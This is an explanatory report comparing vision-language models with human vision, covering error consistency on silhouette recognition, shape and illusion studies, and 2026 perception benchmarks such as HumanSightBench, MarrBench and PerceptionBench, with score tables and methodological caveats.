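| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.0 | 0.452 |
| GPT-5 | 78.5 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.2 | 0.460 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5 | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
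| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7 | 0.389 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8 | 0.372 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1 | 0.478 |

Of the 45 systems, 34 were more accurate than people, including 25 of the 30 vision-language models. Only four of the 34 made errors as consistent with people's as people's are with each other's: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Error consistency rose somewhat between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while in Anthropic's Opus line it rose sharply with version 4.6 and then fell well below its starting point. LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, was less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8, but its errors were more consistent with people's.

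The paper's title overstates its results. Across all 45 systems, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly more human-like (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among the 23 commercial models, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.06, which is effectively zero. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how human-like these models are, but it doesn't make them less so.

The comparison also uses only 80 silhouettes, so a model's accuracy is uncertain by 8 or 9 points either way, and only about a dozen of the 34 systems are clearly more accurate than people. Agreement between people varies widely, with κ from 0.15 to 0.81 for different pairs. The silhouettes have been public for years, so some models may have learned from them.

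The rankings changed on the other tests, so a model can group some kinds of things as people do and not others. GPT-5.5 came closest to people on photographed objects. It chose the same odd one out 56% of the time, while people repeating the task match the usual choice about 86% of the time. None of the seven open models did better on these objects than a program that always picks the same position. GPT-5.5 also did well on colours, at 73.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%.

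These tests also cover only part of what Gestalt psychologists mean by grouping. A filled silhouette has an unbroken outline, so a viewer doesn't need to complete any gaps, and comparing three colours doesn't require grouping marks into a whole. Counting colours in a scatterplot comes closer, but the researchers had no record of individual people's answers for that task. They could only check whether the models' accuracy fell beyond the 6 to 12 colours that people can usually handle, and no family of models showed that pattern.

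### Two hundred networks and the shape of a cat

In September 2026, a study in the journal *iScience* seemed to show the reverse, because people recognised silhouettes much better than deep neural networks did. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were plain black silhouettes. Others showed a texture without an outline, such as fur, or many small copies of an object filling the picture, which kept the object's details but destroyed its overall shape. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions.

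"Deep neural networks" can mean image classifiers, vision encoders or vision-language models, and the press coverage doesn't make clear which the team tested. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that AI misidentified as a "crossword puzzle". Crossword puzzles are one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so at least some of the systems were probably ordinary image classifiers.

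The two silhouette results can both be right. Athreya and Malladi offered 16 options, which makes the task easier than choosing among 48 categories. They also fitted a simple classifier to each encoder's output using other silhouettes, a kind of training that an ordinary image classifier lacks. The commercial vision-language models got no such training within the test, and most still matched or beat people. The *iScience* result is therefore weak evidence about the vision-language models of 2026.

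The summary of an article covering the study, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026), goes further and calls the gap "structural, not fixable". The article itself doesn't support this. It attributes the weakness to training on images in which texture reliably indicates the answer. It lists possible remedies, including new designs, training on 3D models, and penalties for failing on shape alone, but notes that the study didn't measure how much any of these would help.

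Other research suggests that training can help. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* cites work from 2020 in which altering the training images made networks rely less on texture. Bonnen and colleagues' multi-view networks matched people on a different test of shape, and Tu and colleagues got Qwen3-VL to read hidden figures just by blurring the picture. The weakness shared by the networks in the *iScience* study is evidently widespread, since they differed greatly in design and training, but it is not necessarily permanent.

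### An illusion that networks don't have

After watching steady movement in one direction, people see a stationary object as slightly displaced in the opposite direction. Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at York University in Canada used this effect to compare people, monkeys and artificial networks. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) says that people reported the shift and that position signals in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex shifted the same way, but that the networks' signals did not shift from the object's true position.

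The networks were more accurate here, since the object hadn't moved. Kar's team still counts the result as a shortcoming, because it aims to build systems that see as people do and the illusion reflects how the brain uses recent experience.

For many networks, the outcome follows from the design. A network that processes each image separately, with no memory of earlier ones, has to give the same output for the same stationary object whatever came before. This difference can fairly be called "structural", but it is fixable, because designers can add a memory. A vision-language model that receives a video also has the earlier frames in its input, so they could in principle affect its output for the last one. Neuroscience News doesn't name the networks, and its account doesn't suggest that they included such a model.

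### When human errors are useful

Human-likeness matters most when a model stands in for a person. Athreya and Malladi note that vision models already caption charts, write descriptions for people who can't see an image, and check designs on a human viewer's behalf. If a designer wants to know whether readers will confuse two colours on a chart, a model that tells every shade apart will give the wrong answer. In a scene description, whether a cup is "near" the edge of a table or which building "stands out" in a street also depends on what people would notice, and the description is useful only if the listener and the model mean roughly the same thing by such words.

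For other tasks, human biases are a drawback. Someone who asks whether a shelf will fit in an alcove wants the true length, even if the wallpaper creates an illusion. Linsley and colleagues regret that accurate networks have become poor models of the brain, but they accept that the networks' unfamiliar strategies may be valuable in analysing medical images.

Shared errors also make a model's mistakes easier to predict but harder for a person to catch. In the earlier example, the model and the person each got 20 of 100 images wrong. With a κ of 0.5, someone who double-checked only the 20 images the person got wrong would find 12 of the model's 20 errors, compared with four if κ were zero. But if the person checks the model's answers unaided, those 12 errors are the most likely to get through, because the person got those images wrong too. A hospital that wants a second opinion on its scans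 may therefore be better off with an equally accurate model whose mistakes are less like a doctor's.

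## What frontier models could see by November 2026

Many of the lowest scores in earlier studies came from models that newer ones have replaced. In September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues tested six leading systems on 55 benchmarks, including BLINK, BlindTest and BabyVision, and grouped the results into 34 capabilities. GPT-6 Astra did best on most of these capabilities. It matched people at reading text and answering spatial questions about flat images, but was still well behind them at counting and visual recognition. Two benchmarks from November, HumanSightBench and MarrBench, test the remaining weaknesses more closely.

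### GPT-6 Astra against people and specialist programs

The other systems were Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.3. The table gives percentage scores for some of the capabilities that have a human baseline. The last column is Astra's error rate divided by people's.

| Capability | People | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | Astra's errors relative to people's |
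|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 1.0 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 95.8 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 1.0 |
| Visual logic | 87.0 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 1.5 |
| 3D and multiview reasoning | 94.1 | 89.6 | 77.2 | 1.8 |
| Counting | 94.0 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 2.9 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 96.5 | 86.1 | 77.0 | 4.0 |
| Locating a described object in a 3D scene | 95.0 | 73.8 | 63.1 | 5.2 |
| Visual recognition | 98.9 | 77.0 | 72.7 | 21 |

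Astra scores only 4.5 points below people on 3D and multiview reasoning, but Astra makes nearly twice as many errors as people do. The other systems are much further behind, so Astra's performance here isn't typical of frontier models.

The visual recognition category probably covers something harder than naming a cup, which would explain why the score is low even though 2024 models did best at naming objects in the Auckland study. One of the category's reference systems, SEAL, comes from the same paper as V\*, the test of small objects in large photographs. Rasheed and colleagues also favoured benchmarks on which current models still had room to improve, so the scores don't measure how often Astra misreads ordinary pictures.

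The human scores come from the benchmarks' own reports, so different people took different tests under different conditions. This matters most for tasks that require education. All six systems beat the human score of 78.7% on visual mathematics, but that score depends on how much mathematics the participants knew.

Astra beat a specialist program at drawing boxes around objects, scoring 89.1 against 78.4, but specialists were more accurate at reconstructing three-dimensional shape and estimating depth. When Astra reconstructed a scene's shape from several views, its error was 1.40, about 2.3 times the 0.61 of VGGT, the multi-view model that matched people on MOCHI. Its error in estimating depth was 0.63, against a specialist's 0.44. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general systems have improved more at understanding what is in a picture than at measuring it or reconstructing it faithfully.

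Part of that difference may come from how the systems give their answers. VGGT produces geometry directly, whereas the general systems described surfaces and reference depths or wrote code, which software then turned into a full depth map. A person would also struggle to state the depth of every point in a photograph, so although Astra's reconstruction errors put it behind specialist software, they don't show that it is behind people.

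Models fall behind people more clearly on microscope images. Astra scored 23.8 on them, compared with 57.1 for a specialist program and 82.0 for people. In the examples Rasheed and colleagues examined, the models could often find a cell nucleus but not identify its type, which most people would also need training to do.

### Questions that people can answer within a minute

For HumanSightBench, released on 13 November 2026, Su and colleagues wanted questions that require only ordinary looking, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Every question had to pass five checks, which they call gates:

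1. **Question clarity:** the wording settles matters such as whether to count partly hidden objects.
2. **Answer uniqueness:** only one answer is correct.
3. **Visual grounding:** the image alone supports the answer, without outside knowledge.
4. **Human solvability:** three adults, working independently, all give the right answer within 60 seconds.
5. **Text-only filtering:** nobody can work out the answer from the question without the image.

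The researchers then removed questions that models had already mastered, which left 2,876. They gave each of eight models three attempts at every question and reported pass@3, the share of questions answered correctly at least once. For a set S of questions,

pass@3 = (100 / |S|) Σ max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, sᵢ₃),

where sᵢᵣ is 1 if attempt r at question i is correct and 0 otherwise.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 65.6%. This measure is generous, because a model that answers "4", "5" and "6" in three attempts at a counting question gets full credit if any of them is right. Astra gave between one and three correct answers to each question it solved, so its average accuracy on a single attempt is between 21.9% and 65.6%. If every question were equally hard for it and the attempts were independent, that accuracy would be about 30%, since 1 − (1 − 0.30)³ is about 0.66. Questions vary in difficulty, so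 the actual figure is probably higher.

The table gives pass@3 in per cent for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen 3.8-Max, which came second.

| Category | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen 3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (counting and abstract concepts) | 164 | 11.6 | 31.7 | 31.1 |
| Semantic recognition | 201 | 38.3 | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 181 | 46.4 | 83.4 | 61.9 |
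| Visual tracking | 118 | 29.7 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Understanding of space | 172 | 33.1 | 65.1 | 64.5 |
| Reading text | 1,318 | 28.8 | 58.0 | 62.7 |
| Shapes and charts | 722 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| All questions | 2,876 | 37.2 | 65.6 | 63.9 |

Counting was the hardest of the benchmark's 21 abilities. Astra solved 36 of the 131 counting questions (27.5%), and no other model did better. In an earlier round of results, there were 61.8% of these questions on which all eight models failed every attempt.

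Su and colleagues illustrate four kinds of failure, using questions that Astra and three other models all got wrong:

- **Prior substitution:** a speech bubble in a comic contains the misspelt word "cirto". Every model read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt.
- **Pseudo-measurement:** the task was to count the rings of one exact colour. The models wrote about coordinates as they counted, but their totals ranged from 16 to 171. The right answer was 106, and Astra answered 56, 78 and 121.
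- **Failure to integrate a whole:** zigzag stripes hide a panda. The models answered "cat", "tiger" or "fox", apparently from details such as the shape of the ears.
- **Orientation collapse:** a cartoon fox faces the viewer but looks to the left. All the models said it was looking at the viewer.

The misspelt word resembles the altered chessboards of earlier tests, where models answered as if the boards were normal, and the panda resembles the hidden figures that Qwen3-VL could see once the images were blurred. The researchers don't claim to know how common each pattern is or what causes it. The ring question also seems to conflict with their own rules, because reviewers were supposed to reject questions that needed extensive counting, and a person would have to pick out and count almost two matching rings every second to finish in 60 seconds.

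HumanSightBench has no overall human score. The fourth gate makes people's accuracy close to 100% by design, because questions that people got wrong were revised or dropped unless a further review attributed the mistake to the person. Other adults would probably make some mistakes on the remaining questions. Because the benchmark favours questions that people got right and models got wrong, the gap between people and models is wider than it would be on a random sample of pictures.

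### Why one model scores 82.7% and 27.5% at counting

GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% on counting in Rasheed and colleagues' test but 27.5% in Su and colleagues' test, even though the second test allowed three attempts. The second score is probably lower mainly because that test left out questions that models had mastered.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers 827 of 1,000 counting questions correctly, and the researchers remove 760 questions that models reliably get right. The model now has 67 correct answers among the remaining 240 questions, a score of 28%, although its ability hasn't changed. Su and colleagues don't report how many questions they removed, so nobody can calculate the score on the original set from the 27.5%.

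The questions also differ. Rasheed and colleagues list PixMo-Count and CountQA, which test counting in general, while HumanSightBench includes scenes with more than a hundred matching objects. So a user who asks Astra to count the people in a holiday photograph shouldn't expect it to fail three times out of four.

*PhysCount* (2026) supports the view that counting remains a weakness and that the low score isn't only a product of the filter. The benchmark tests whether models count physical objects or their appearances in an image. For example, a cup in front of a mirror is one object that appears twice. Five people averaged 97.10 on the overall score, while Astra got 20.77. On the part about appearances, Astra's counts were off by about three on average and people's by 0.04.

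### Drawing what the model sees

A model can identify a gland or a crack in a picture without being able to locate its edges exactly. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in ten models by having them draw their answers. Its 54 tasks follow an order based on David Marr's stages of vision, from tracing edges to mapping the parts of a room that furniture hides.

The model can view the whole picture or an enlarged part, with grid lines that show coordinates. It then writes a program that draws the answer, for example by filling in the outline of each gland in a microscope image. The program runs on a machine without the image, so the model can't hand the task to an edge detector or another vision program. Software then compares the drawing with a hidden answer.

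Each task has between two and five measures. Credit on a measure depends on the error e:

credit = (e₀ − e) / (e₀ − e₁), limited to between 0 and 1,

where e₁ is the largest error that earns full credit and e₀ the smallest that earns none. If these were 2 and 10 pixels, an outline that was 4 pixels off would earn 0.75. Some measures also include a penalty that stops a model from scoring well by marking everything.

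The table gives the scores, out of 100, of the three best models.

| Type of task | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and strokes | 75.7 | 65.5 | 76.1 |
| Grouping | 80.5 | 73.5 | 60.9 |
| Surfaces and light | 58.4 | 53.9 | 62.4 |
| Hidden structure | 46.5 | 47.2 | 48.7 |
| Motion and change | 62.5 | 64.6 | 60.3 |
| Restoration | 60.5 | 56.9 | 73.6 |
| Layout and graphics | 94.7 | 93.2 | 68.7 |
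| Science and industry | 62.1 | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| All 54 tasks | 65.2 | 60.2 | 60.2 |

Gemini's lead is uncertain. Most tasks have only one test input, each model tried each task once, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (56.3 to 73.9 for Gemini, 51.3 to 69.2 for the other two). The next model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored much lower, at 37.8.

Tang and colleagues also scored coarse and pixel-level measures separately within the same tasks. All ten models scored higher on the coarse measures, by 14.0 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 36.4 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The models' difficulty with exact boundaries isn't just a result of strict marking, because conventional image-processing programs scored about 2 points higher on the pixel-level measures than on the coarse ones.

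The models may still be having difficulty with drawing. A model has to see the boundary, remember where it was, and write code that reproduces it, and the researchers acknowledge they can't tell which of these steps fails. When Qwen3.8-Max drew 12 straight strips instead of 11 irregular glands, it may have misjudged the shapes or just chosen ones that were easy to program. The rules also forbid large blocks of data in the program, which makes a fine network of blood vessels laborious to draw. On retinal images, a specialist program with direct access to the pixels scored 97.5, while the best of the ten models scored 18.8.

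Drawing skill matters most for the weakest models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which came last, submitted a finished answer in only 26% of its runs. In the rest, software graded whatever program it had written by the end. The top three models submitted at least 90% of the time. They could also lay their drawings over the original picture and correct any mismatch they noticed, so clumsy code alone is less likely to explain their errors. Some of those errors were omissions. When asked to mark the two defects on a circuit board, Gemini looked at 70 views and found both, while Claude looked at 7 and missed a thin trace.

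Both models scored much higher on computer-generated images than on real ones. Gemini scored 73.8 on generated images and 40.8 on real ones, and Claude scored 72.4 and 25.4. Real pictures may be harder to see accurately, but they are also harder to redraw. A program created each generated scene, so a fairly short program can reproduce the answer, and the researchers confirmed this by writing one that scored 100 for each of those 40 tasks. For a photograph of real tissue, there may be no such program. The two groups also contain different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

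Tang and colleagues report no human baseline, so MarrBench doesn't measure a gap between models and people. Some tasks require details that the picture doesn't fully determine, such as the shape of a floor behind furniture, and even a careful person wouldn't score 100 on those. Letting people trace their answers with a mouse would show how much of each task can be done from the picture. To isolate drawing skill, researchers could give the models a written list of the correct boundary points and check whether their programs reproduced it.

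### PerceptionBench and the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

PerceptionBench, the test of ten visual abilities on which training with computer screens helped, has a public leaderboard. Yao and colleagues list its scores as of 21 September 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol led and GPT-6 Astra was not yet listed. The table gives the top three models' accuracy in per cent, overall and on six of the abilities.

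| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating things | 76.7 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
| Comparison | 67.0 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Counting | 62.4 | 59.7 | 52.9 |
| Depth | 55.5 | 52.4 | 51.5 |
| Reading text | 54.9 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 26.9 | 41.7 | 45.0 |
| All ten abilities | 59.7 | 58.5 | 57.2 |

The three leading models score within 3 points of one another overall but have different weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol is the best at locating things but by far the worst of the three at avoiding hallucination.

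The most striking change between frontier releases was on HumanSightBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 37.2% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6%. Accuracy at tracing lines, which had been among the most persistent failures in earlier tests, rose from 28.0% to 84.0%, although on only 25 questions. Accuracy at recognising contours rose from 24.6% to 68.9%.

The rise probably overstates the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol's starting score looks low. It beat Kimi K2.6, an older open model, by 17 points on PerceptionBench but trailed it by 5 points on HumanSightBench. The filter used to remove easy questions may be responsible. Su and colleagues don't name the models they used for it, but if GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, the filter would have removed questions it could answer, lowering its score more than a later model's. Differences in settings could also have lowered its score.

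Counting improved less between the two OpenAI models, and not on every test. Astra solved 27.5% of HumanSightBench's counting questions, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On *PhysCount*, Astra scored 20.77, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 21.73, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 36.45.

### Scale or method

These scores don't show whether Astra sees better because it is larger or because OpenAI trained it differently. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't separate their effects.

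Results from open models show that a change of method can produce gains of this size. Crop-and-enlarge training by Yao and colleagues raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model's score on PerceptionBench from 46.6% to 59.67% without increasing the model's size. That is about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the leaderboard, though the leaderboard may use different settings. Enlarging the crops mattered as much as the training, since the same trained model scored 52.2% when its crops were not enlarged.

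Size made less difference on *PhysCount*. Three Qwen3.5 models with 35 billion, 122 billion and 397 billion parameters scored 25.70, 26.03 and 27.95. A newer Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion scored 28.84. Its higher score may reflect better training, but it may also use more parameters for each token than the largest Qwen3.5 model, which uses only about 17 billion.

### Results for the newest models

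Gemini 4 has results on two of these visual tests. Gemini 4 Argon led MarrBench and ranked above GPT-6 Astra in *OpenHome* (2026), which has 2,254 questions about home-camera videos. Astra scored 76.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.8%, so Gemini 4 Argon was at least 12.8 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models ran at a low reasoning setting. The questions cover perception, reasoning and what the researchers call insight, so better sight may account for only some of the gain.

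HumanSightBench and MarrBench both tested earlier OpenAI models, and MarrBench also tested Claude Opus 5.5. Neither tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in November, so the benchmarks' top scores may already understate what the best models can see.
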